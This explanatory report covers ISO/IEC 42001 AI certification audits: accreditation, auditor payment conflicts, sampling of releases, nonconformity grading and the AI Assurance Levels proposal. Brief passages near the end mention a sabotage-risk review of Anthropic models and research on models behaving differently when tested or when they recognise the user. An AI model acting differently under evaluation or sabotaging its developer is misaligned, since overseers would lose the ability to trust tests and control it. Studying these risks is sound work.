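Without accreditation, a customer can rely only on the certification body's own claim that it follows these rules. An accreditation body can watch the certification body's auditors at work as well as review its paperwork. In 2025, UKAS reported that it was conducting these witnessed assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies, including Schellman, were then close to finishing UKAS's pilot programme, and twelve more had applied.

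BSI was the first certification body that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025 and said it also holds accreditation from the Dutch body RvA (BSI, 2025). The UKAS accreditation came almost two years after the standard appeared and ten months after Anthropic announced its certificate under ANAB. A certification body missing from one accreditation register may appear in another.

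The quickest way to verify a certificate is to look up its issuer in the accreditation body's register. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* directs readers to one they can browse by category. An accreditation mark alone proves little. In November 2025, IAS reported in *False Claims of Accreditation* that QSI Cert Co. had issued a food-safety certificate bearing the IAS symbol, although its accreditation did not cover food safety. IAS refused to recognise the certificate.

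Accreditation can also end. ANAB publishes a list of withdrawals that gives the date and reason for each and shows whether it covers the firm's whole accreditation or only one standard. Many recent withdrawals were voluntary or followed an acquisition, so a withdrawal doesn't prove misconduct. After any withdrawal, though, someone should ask who now oversees the certificates the firm issued.

A customer who cannot find a scope statement on a developer's website can ask the certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the body to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, apart from exceptional cases such as those involving security.

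### When the audited company pays

Despite these checks, the company still pays its own auditor and can choose another next time. A certification body known for strict audits may therefore lose clients to a more lenient competitor. NABCB (2018), India's accreditation body for certifiers, raises this concern in its advice to buyers and responds that accreditation is the only objective way to distinguish between certification bodies. Accreditation is a reasonable basis for choosing an auditor, but it does not change who pays the auditor.

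The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest firms for auditing working conditions. The auditors checked for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations of the codes of conduct that brands impose on their suppliers. The brand paid for some of the audits, and the factory or an agent paid for others.

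Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, because better-run factories might be more likely to pay, which would skew a simple comparison of the two groups. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors, the number of previous audits and other factors. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or about 5.9 instead of the average of 6.5.

The auditors' own characteristics made a difference of similar size:

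- If someone on the team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer violations.
- Each additional training course taken by the best-trained member went with 0.14 more violations, so a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.
- Longer service at the auditing firm went with more reported violations, but each extra year added less.
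- All-female teams reported about 0.35 more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams nearly half a violation more.
- A graduate degree made no significant difference, and neither did arriving unannounced.

The study counts only the violations that auditors reported, and the actual number is unknown. The researchers could not establish why the auditors differed, so the result for repeat visits might reflect friendship with managers, habit or both. AI developers also differ from garment factories, where an auditor can easily check whether an exit is locked. An auditor who has to judge whether a risk assessment is "valid" has more room for leniency, so payment could matter more in audits of AI developers, although the study cannot show that.

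Another reason 8% may understate the problem for AI certification is that an AI developer seeking a certificate can shop around for an easier auditor, while the factories that paid for audits in the study had little chance to do so. One firm did all the audits, and the brands nearly always decided which factories it would audit. Short and colleagues also cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services. On the other hand, a certification body for AI has an accreditation body overseeing it and a reputation to protect among a small number of prominent clients. The net effect of these pressures on ISO/IEC 42001 audits is unknown.

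### Two certified companies and a disputed scheme

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. The factory had obtained a certificate for SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, just weeks earlier. Locked emergency exits and barred windows had trapped some workers, and Short and colleagues call these clear violations of the standard. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but that does not explain why the exits were locked.

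RINA, an Italian certification body, had issued the certificate after a local contractor carried out the inspection. RINA was accredited for SA8000, so a buyer who looked it up would have found no problem. The case is a warning about subcontracting in particular, because the firm named on a certificate may never have sent its own employees to the site.

In the second case, the certified company committed the fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, audited PIP's quality system under European rules for medical devices. Its auditors made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). PIP knew about every visit in advance, and the auditors did not examine its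 business records or have any implants inspected. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women.

The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The court ruled that the certifier had no general duty to arrive unannounced, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence of a problem. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim, while the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it.

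In both cases the auditors could have found the problem with ordinary methods, by trying the doors or reading the invoices. At an AI developer, auditors could similarly compare the bills for computing power with the company's list of declared training runs. If a large run appears in the bills but not on the list, the company has either kept poor records or hidden something.

The third case involves Delve, an American startup founded in 2023 that sells software to help companies prepare for security and privacy audits. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, and one of its founders told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. In March, an anonymous former client published a long accusation in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The accusation, which the company disputes, is mostly about SOC 2 reports, with some claims about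 ISO/IEC 27001. The client alleged that Delve gave customers invented records of board meetings and tests, drafted the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent nearly all its customers to two audit firms that signed whatever they received.

Part of the evidence was a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises an analysis that found nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. In all 259 reports that covered a period, the auditor's conclusions were identical, including a sentence with a missing word.

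Delve denies the accusations. It told customers that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the conclusions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the company's chief executive, wrote that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots. He said the disputed documents were templates of a kind common in the industry, meant only as starting points. But he apologised that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered customers free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that touched the auditors' work.

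None of the evidence proves fraud, but some of it is stronger than the rest. Audit reports contain a lot of standard wording, so repeated sentences could come from a shared template, as Delve's defence implies. The allegation that conclusions existed before the observation period ended is more serious, because an honest template cannot contain the result of an unfinished test. The theft Delve alleges would not make the documents false, and its changes to the audit process suggest that it had been too close to the auditors' work.

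In the former client's account, DeepDelver also admits that the client's own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The price had fallen from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales talks, with an ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a security test included. The customer also wanted a quick pass, although conflicts of interest in auditing are usually blamed on the auditor. Anyone commissioning an ISO/IEC 42001 audit could face the same temptation, particularly if a large sale depends on the certificate.

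### Proposals for better auditors

Short and colleagues suggest several remedies that need no new institution. Whoever relies on an audit can insist on well-trained auditors, require the audit firm to rotate them, and ask about the make-up of the team. Their interviews indicated that clients could influence which auditors came but very rarely did. Rotation can slow an audit of an AI developer, because a new auditor may need days to understand how the developer trains and releases its models. One compromise is to keep one auditor who knows the company and replace the others.

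A more radical remedy would stop the audited company from choosing and paying its own auditor, as a randomised experiment with pollution auditors did in the Indian state of Gujarat. A group of large customers could do something similar for AI by paying into a common fund that appoints the auditor. No such fund exists for ISO/IEC 42001, and the developer would have to agree to open its records to an auditor it had not chosen.

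The British government has concentrated on competence. In September 2025 it published DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for a market that then included more than 524 companies. As ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) explains, the department considered three ways of raising quality:

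- Professional certification or registration would assess individual auditors, but training providers would first have to develop the courses and qualifications.
- Process certification would assess a particular method, such as a bias audit. It could bring consistency quickly, but it could be expensive for small firms, and the methods might soon go out of date.
- Accreditation would have UKAS assess whole firms, as it already does for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Its weakness is that few technical standards exist for other kinds of AI assurance.

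The government chose to start with the profession because, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025), it considered the market too young for general requirements for certifying assurance firms. The roadmap promised a skills framework, an £11 million fund for new methods, and a consortium to work towards a profession. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that by June 2026 the consortium had divided up the work, with BCS, the British professional body for computing, leading on professionalisation.

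The roadmap is also useful on access. According to ICAEW, the department thinks auditors will need information including a system's inputs and outputs, the model's algorithm and parameters, and how the company manages changes. An auditor with all of that could do much more than read policies. But none of the three models changes who chooses and pays the auditor, so a better-qualified auditor could still have a reason to go easy on a client. The same concern applies to the auditors that developers are hiring under the White House accord.

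### Questions to put to a certificate

A customer, regulator or board member can ask the company or the certification body these questions. Finding the answers to the first five should take an afternoon, while the others may require the company's cooperation.

1. Does the scope statement on the certificate itself name the product in question? A badge or press release is no substitute.
2. Which stages and roles does it cover? If it omits training, research or internal use of unreleased models, the company should say in writing whether the auditor examined them.
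3. Do the listed sites include the places where the relevant staff work?
4. Who issued the certificate, when does it expire, and does the certification body confirm that it is still valid?
5. Does the certification body's accreditation cover ISO/IEC 42001, and did it do so on the date of issue?
6. Did the auditors work under ISO/IEC 42006, and which of them had experience with the kind of system the company builds?
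7. Did the certification body send its own employees or a contractor, and how often had the same people audited the company before?
8. What else does the certification body sell to the company, and did a consultant or software vendor arrange the audit?
9. Will the company show its Statement of Applicability and its criteria for acceptable risk, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary?
10. Did the auditors choose which records to examine and write their own conclusions, or did they work from a selection and a draft that somebody else had prepared?

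## Carrying out the certification audit

A first certification audit takes a few months, and much of that time is the gap between two visits. On the first visit, the auditors read the company's documents. On the second, they check whether people follow them. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certification bodies seeking accreditation in India, reproduces many of the rules from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 clause by clause.

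### Application and audit days

In its application, the company states the scope it wants, its sites, staff and outsourced work, and whether a consultant helped to build its management system. The certification body checks that it has auditors with the right knowledge, and it can decline the job. It must also ask whether the company intends to withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well the controls work. If the auditors need that material to do their job, the audit cannot take place until the company arranges access. Frontier developers guard their code and training data closely, so the access agreed at this stage can determine how deep the audit goes.

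Certification bodies measure audit length in auditor days, so two auditors working five days use ten. The number depends mainly on how many people work on AI within the scope and on the company's role. The figures below come from *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by the American audit firm Sensiba, which attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006.

| People working on AI | Producer only | Provider or user only | Several roles |
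| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 86–125 | 12 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Auditor days rise much more slowly than headcount. A ten-person company with several roles gets 0.65 auditor days per person, and a 175-person company gets 0.1. Sensiba's figures stop at 175 people, although the largest AI developers employ thousands.

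A company's role affects the length of its audit more than its exact headcount does. A company with 100 people working on AI gets 8 audit days if it counts only as a provider, but 16 if it also counts as a producer because it trains its own models. Leaving out 20 of those people would shorten the audit by only one day. Contractors count toward the headcount, and part-time work counts as a fraction of a full-time job.

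Certification bodies then adjust the base figure. NSAI, Ireland's national standards and certification body, applies percentages for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and third-party arrangements. The auditors may divide the total time among themselves but may not shorten it. If they find nonconformities, they get extra time to check the corrections.

Even 16 days, at eight hours a day, gives the auditors only 128 hours. Split equally among the seven main clauses and the 38 controls in Annex A, that is less than three hours for each, including meetings and the report, so the auditors have to sample.

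### Stage 1: documents and readiness

Stage 1 usually lasts one or two days. The auditor reads the scope, the AI policy, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the Statement of Applicability, and meets the people who run the management system. The auditor is checking that the system's design meets the standard and that the company is ready for stage 2. For example, the company needs at least one completed internal audit and one management review by then, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a client note from the British certification body LRQA.

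Suppose a company trains and sells an AI assistant and has released 40 updates in the past year. To meet the standard's deployment requirement, it has a procedure under which the head of product safety must approve the test results in writing before every release.

At stage 1, the auditor reads this procedure and looks for gaps. For example, it might not define whether a change to the assistant's instructions counts as a release, or name who approves an urgent fix at night or any release while the head of product safety is on holiday. The auditor reports each gap as an area of concern, which could become a nonconformity at stage 2.

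The certification body reviews the stage 1 report before starting stage 2, which it can postpone or cancel. Tamura puts the usual gap between the stages at 4 to 12 weeks, which gives the company time to fix any problems the auditor found. If the gap exceeds six months, the company may have to repeat stage 1.

### Stage 2: one requirement from procedure to practice

Stage 2 takes three to nine days or more according to Tamura, and one to three weeks according to Sigman, depending on the scope. It mainly checks whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines audit evidence as verifiable information relevant to the requirements. A manager's assurance that "we review everything" therefore doesn't count as evidence until the auditor can confirm it.

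To check review before release, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Ask for the list of releases straight from the software that puts updates live. A spreadsheet that staff prepared for the audit might leave some out.
2. Pick eight of the 40 releases.
3. Ask for the test report and the approval for each one. The version numbers should match, and the approval should come before the release. An approval at 16:10 for a release at 15:30 came too late, even though both have the same date.
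4. Interview the approver about one of the eight. What did they look at, what would have made them refuse, and when did they last refuse? Forty approvals without a refusal would not breach the standard, but the auditor should then ask whether any release could have failed.
5. Ask an engineer to attempt a release without approval in a test environment.

The auditor can learn more from the last step than from the other four. If the software blocks the release, the auditor has evidence about every release since the company installed the block, as long as nobody can switch it off unnoticed. LRQA includes this sort of "functional testing" in stage 2, which tests the control rather than the model.

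### How much a sample can miss

Suppose that 2 of the 40 releases skipped review and the auditor picks 8 at random. The chance that the first of the two falls outside the sample is 32 in 40, and if it does, the chance for the second is 31 in 39. The chance that the auditor misses both is therefore (32 × 31)/(40 × 39), or about 64%.

A sample of 20 reduces the chance of missing both to (20 × 19)/(40 × 39), or about 24%. The auditor would have to check 31 of the 40 releases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

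Small samples are more likely to detect widespread neglect than isolated lapses. If 5 of the 40 releases had skipped review, a random sample of eight would miss them all 31% of the time. If 11 had skipped it, the sample would miss them all about 6% of the time. A clean sample of eight is therefore fairly good evidence that staff do not habitually skip reviews, but poor evidence that they never do. That may be enough for a retailer's chatbot, but at a frontier developer, the one release that skipped review could be the one with a dangerous new ability.

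ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for "appropriate sampling" without fixing a sample size. Even in financial auditing, a much older field, the British audit regulator, the FRC, found substantial variation in firms' sampling methods. It advised companies' audit committees to understand how their auditors obtain evidence. A company commissioning an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can ask how many releases the auditors intend to check and how they will choose them.

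An auditor who chooses releases by risk can often find more skipped reviews than one who chooses at random. People tend to skip reviews when they are in a hurry, so if 10 of the 40 releases were urgent fixes, the auditor might pick six of those and two of the other 30.

| Where the two unreviewed releases are | Chance of missing both |
| --- | --- |
| Both among the urgent fixes | 13% |
| One in each group | 37% |
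| Both among the routine releases | 87% |

With the same eight releases, the auditor cuts the chance of a miss from 64% to 13% if the guess about urgent fixes is right, but raises it to 87% if the guess is wrong. Another drawback of relying on judgement, ISO (2025) notes in its draft auditing guidelines, is that nobody can calculate how uncertain the result is. An auditor can reduce both problems by choosing some of the releases at random.

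The auditor also has to focus on the right risk. A process can fail more often where less money is involved, so DeSilva, writing for auditors, is wrong to suggest that concentrating on the customers who bring in 80% of revenue would give 80% confidence in how a process works. At an AI developer, a powerful model used only by the company's own researchers might bring in no revenue.

Samples chosen by the company are much less reliable. If staff know which two releases skipped review, they can leave both out, and the auditor will miss them whether the sample contains eight releases or 38. Even honest staff may hand over the tidiest files because those are the easiest to find.

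The AUASB, which sets auditing standards in Australia, requires financial auditors to give every item a chance of selection. If they cannot test a selected item in any suitable way, they must count it as a failure of the control. An ISO auditor who followed the second rule would not accept a substitute when staff could not find an approval.

### Minor and major nonconformities

The auditor must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. LRQA grades a nonconformity as major if part of the management system is missing or has broken down, or if the evidence raises "significant doubt" that the company can meet its policies, its public commitments or the law. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not yet significantly damaged the system but could if it got worse.

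| What the auditor finds | Likely grade |
| --- | --- |
| One approval of the eight came 40 minutes after the release, and the update had passed its tests | Minor |
| A colleague without the authority to do so approved one routine release during a holiday | Minor |
| Three of the eight releases have no approval, and engineers say they skip review when they are busy | Major |
| Nobody reviewed any release for three months because the approver's job was vacant | Major |
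| One release went out without approval after failing a safety test | Probably major |

The last case, like the first, is a single lapse, but it casts doubt on whether the procedure can stop a release when it matters. Another auditor might still grade it as minor if the company had caught the mistake within minutes and withdrawn the update. Several minor nonconformities with the same cause can also add up to a major one.

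Companies often argue that a lapse was a one-off. The AUASB lets financial auditors accept this explanation only in "extremely rare circumstances" and after extra checks. An ISO auditor who finds one unreviewed release in a sample of eight would be wise to check more records before accepting it, because if the sample were typical, there would be five unreviewed releases in the whole year.

If the company and the auditors cannot agree on a finding, the auditors record the disagreement and refer it to the certification body. The auditors may not soften a nonconformity by calling it an "opportunity for improvement".

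### Correction and the decision to certify

The company then corrects each nonconformity and deals with its cause, as clause 10 requires. For example, if it released an update without reviewing it, it might review the update and change its release software to prevent a repeat. The auditors are not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution because of the ban on consulting.

For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the company's plan to correct it before issuing the certificate. For a major one, the certification body must verify that the company has made the correction and that the correction works. LRQA arranges a follow-up audit for this. If the certification body cannot verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must conduct another stage 2 before recommending certification.

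Someone who was not on the audit team then makes the certification decision, using the audit report, the company's responses and the team's recommendation. ISO/IEC 42006 allows this person to have only general knowledge of the subject, as long as a qualified colleague reviews the report. Such a review can catch a conclusion that the evidence does not support or a major problem that the team graded as minor, but not an unreviewed release that the auditors never sampled.

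The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability that the auditors used. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products as certified.

### Surveillance and recertification

A certificate lasts three years. The certification body must carry out the first surveillance audit within 12 months of its certification decision and at least one in each calendar year after that, except in a year with a recertification audit. LRQA normally visits every six months. Tamura says a surveillance audit takes a third of the time of the initial audit and lasts two to five days or more. At that ratio, a company whose initial audit took 16 auditor days would have a surveillance audit of about five auditor days.

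During a surveillance audit, the auditors must look at internal audits, management review, complaints, changes, progress towards objectives, earlier nonconformities and how the company advertises its certificate. According to Sigman, they concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. If both surveillance audits leave out a particular control, it may go nearly three years without outside examination.

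Surveillance also involves less independent checking, because the certification body can keep a certificate in force based on the team leader's conclusion, without a separate decision, unless the team finds a major nonconformity or something else that could lead to suspension. The certification body must still monitor its auditors' reports.

An AI developer can change a lot in a year. The company must tell the certification body without delay about anything that could affect its ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new sites, changes of key staff and major changes to the management system, but not a much more capable model. A customer who cares about this should ask whether the certification contract requires the company to report one. The certification body may carry out an audit at short notice or unannounced after a complaint or a significant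 change.

Audit length should also reflect changes in the company. European Accreditation quotes an IAF rule that certification bodies must review the planned audit time at every surveillance and recertification audit. A developer that has doubled its staff since its first audit should therefore expect a longer audit.

When LRQA finds a major nonconformity at a surveillance audit, it arranges a special visit, normally within three months, as the first step towards suspending the certificate. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid. If the company does not resolve the problem in time, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or remove the affected activities from its scope.

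Recertification covers the whole management system again. The company has to correct any major nonconformity, and the certification body has to verify the correction, before the old certificate expires. If they miss the date, they have six months to finish the outstanding work. After that, the company needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

### The AWS certificate and its first surveillance audit

In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) became the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for companies; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later, Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reported that the audit had produced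 "no findings".

A reader can infer that the auditors came back about when the rules required and recorded no nonconformity in what they examined. They may also have recorded no opportunities for improvement, which Tamura counts as findings, but Patil does not define "finding". The result is mildly reassuring, because a management system that existed only for the first audit would have had a year to decay. A surveillance audit must also cover internal audits and complaints, so missed audits or neglected complaints are hard to hide.

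However, a clean result can come from either a well-run company or an undemanding auditor, and Patil gives no details that would help to tell which. The announcement does not name the certification body or give the number of auditor days, the controls examined or the size of any sample. If the auditors checked 8 releases out of 40, they could easily have missed two bad ones, whereas if they checked 31, they would probably have found at least one.

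A customer could learn more from the surveillance report, which must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability, describe significant changes since the last audit and explain how the company resolved earlier nonconformities. Under the usual timetable, AWS was due for another surveillance audit in 2026 and will need recertification by about November 2027.

### How audits go wrong

Records created just before the visit are a common problem and hard to judge. A new management system will have many recent records because the company has to complete an internal audit and a management review before stage 2. A recent record is honest if it carries the date on which somebody wrote it rather than an earlier one.

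To detect invented records, the auditor can compare the date on a document with its version history, or the minutes of a meeting with the participants' calendars. A year's worth of quarterly risk reviews saved in the same week is suspicious, as are minutes that list someone who was on leave as present. ISO's draft guidelines advise auditors to check that information is complete, correct, consistent and current. Checking consistency is particularly useful because anyone who invents a record has to make it agree with all the others. An AI developer's own models could write a year of plausible minutes in an afternoon, so polished text is weak evidence that a record is genuine.

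Other problems leave different signs.

| What goes wrong | Signs |
| --- | --- |
| The company chooses the sample | Staff have a folder of examples ready, or offer another release when a file is missing |
| The auditors stop at the documents | The report cites policies but no dated records, and the auditors interviewed only managers |
| Staff have rehearsed their answers | Several people use the same phrases, or the guide who accompanies the auditor answers for them |
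| The auditors know too little about AI | They ask about passwords and training courses but never about test data or release criteria |
| The audit is too short | The company trains models, but the certification body calculated the time for a provider only |
| The auditors soften their findings | An "opportunity for improvement" describes a requirement that the company has not met |
| The company fixes only the symptom | The same nonconformity returns a year later, or the answer to every finding is to retrain staff |

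Auditors may lack expertise even when the certification body follows the rules. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year has to relate to AI. The team as a whole must know enough to cover the client's systems. A company that doubts an auditor's expertise can object before the audit starts, and the certification body must replace the auditor if the objection is valid.

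The certificate shows almost none of these signs. The audit report is more useful because it must list the team members, the dates and places of the audit, the units audited, any departures from the plan and any unresolved disagreements. The report is confidential, but the certification body can disclose it with the company's written consent.

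## What a certificate does not establish

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate records an outside auditor's finding that a company's management system met the standard on the dates of the audit, within a stated scope and apart from any minor nonconformities the company had promised to correct. It does not establish the broader things buyers often want to know, such as whether a model is safe to offer to their customers. Some certification bodies warn against reading the certificate that broadly. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere states that it "shall in no way imply that the organization's products, processes or services" are certified, even those in scope.

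### The model and the accepted risk

An auditor can recommend certification without prompting the company's model. The requirements concern how the company manages AI, so the auditor checks that the company set release criteria, ran its tests and kept the results. For the health chatbot described earlier, the auditor would read the doctors' grades for the 5,000 answers but would not regrade the answers.

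Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that certification was never meant to show more than this. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* states that a quality certificate does not mean that the product itself is certified or better than its competitors. A buyer who wants evidence about a model can look for results from organisations that test models, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute.

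A certificate is useful to a buyer who knows that it covers a company's management system and not the behavior of its AI systems, but marketing tends to blur this difference. In announcing its certificate, Anthropic listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the elements of its management system. The auditor's finding concerns only how the company tests and monitors its systems, but a hurried reader could take the phrase as an outside finding that they behave as intended.

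ISO/IEC 42006, as reproduced by NABCB, requires certification bodies to have insurance for injury, property damage and financial loss, but a note states that this "is not product liability". The insurance covers damage that arises when a client breaches its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, so it may not pay someone harmed by a certified company's chatbot.

The auditor also does not judge whether the risk the company accepted is tolerable, because the company writes its own risk criteria. An auditor can still object if the company applies those criteria inconsistently or ignores its own impact assessment. The best defence of leaving the criteria to the company is that a certification body has no mandate to decide how many wrong doses the public should accept. That is a convincing reason for certification bodies not to set the limit, but where the law sets no limit, the company's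 own is the only one. Reviewers conducting an adequacy review can criticise the company's choice but cannot overrule it.

### Deception, scope and change

Certification auditors can sometimes catch invented records by comparing dates, but they cannot search an office or seize a server. If a company keeps a whole project out of its records, auditors may have nothing to compare. Financial auditing has faced this problem for much longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent "expectations gap" between the public, who believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors, who see their job as more modest.

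Auditors can reasonably trust a company's records in ordinary commerce. Most companies are presumably not lying, and treating every client as a suspect would make audits much more expensive and staff much less forthcoming. Falsifying records is also risky, because a false approval with a name and date on it is better evidence against a company than a missing one. But these are weak grounds for trusting a developer that could gain billions by releasing a model a month before its competitors.

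Under the audit contract, the auditor examines only what the company chose to include in the scope. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the certified "organisation" can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical of the rest. Even if the finding about that system is correct, a research model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions may carry most of the risk.

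Every audit has a limited scope, which the certification body states on the certificate. A bank that buys one product may need to know only about that product. The public also needs to know whether the developer's unreleased models are secure, because a thief who steals one can harm people who never bought anything from the developer.

The auditor also cannot vouch for a system the developer has changed since the visit. A developer can alter a product's behaviour without retraining the model by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or rewriting its instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading "within days or weeks".

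The best defence of management-system auditing here is that it examines the procedure for handling changes, which usually lasts longer than any version of the model. Brundage and colleagues themselves suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, and certification auditors return roughly that often. They also recommend separate reviews for events such as training runs and releases, and continuous automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. A certificate involves neither, so a customer can infer from it that the company had a working procedure in March, for example, but not that staff followed it for last week's release.

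### What stronger claims require

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. Each level requires more access and effort than the one below, and auditors take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model), including with safeguards off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any concealment |
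| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of models; samples of training logs; records of computing power and past incidents; repeats of the company's own tests; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
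| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

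In the paper's examples, auditors at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

Stronger assurance is expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already feasible and AAL-2 feasible by the middle of the year if the industry invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

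METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that two of its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read both the full and redacted drafts and assessed the argument. METR (2026) did the same for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted report. A certification auditor would check that Anthropic had assessed such a risk, whereas METR gave an opinion on whether the assessment was right.

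The scale's definitions imply that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit as a whole falls below AAL-1, since even AAL-1 auditors test a system for dangerous abilities. But certification auditors examine the organisation more closely than AAL-1 requires. When they compare release dates with approvals and ask engineers what happens in practice, they do a kind of work that the scale puts at AAL-2, although they do it in days instead of months and against more general criteria. Adding a separate model test to a certificate would still not amount to AAL-2, because somebody would also have to repeat the company's own tests and check that the tested model was the one customers use.

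Most outside assessment of frontier AI has the opposite gap. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, assessors concentrated on technical systems, often just the models, and paid little attention to how companies govern risk or to their safety culture. An auditor examining a frontier developer's internal processes therefore has few precedents. Certification is somewhat more valuable than its critics allow because it regularly brings in an outsider to look at those processes.

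The scale's four levels are a proposal, and several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from a larger market for audits. More access may also help less than the scale implies. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He also worries that auditors who work inside a company will befriend its staff and find it harder to criticise them. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would have somebody other than the audited company pay the auditors, but this would not stop auditors from befriending the company's staff.

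### Testing has limits too

Relying on model tests instead of certificates raises a different problem, because a model may behave differently during a test. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published research with Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, on what they call user awareness. They changed the apparent user's identity and kept the task the same. Models often have identifying information about the user in ordinary use, since coding tools such as Claude Code include the user's email address in the text the model processes. Models can also identify some authors from their writing style alone.

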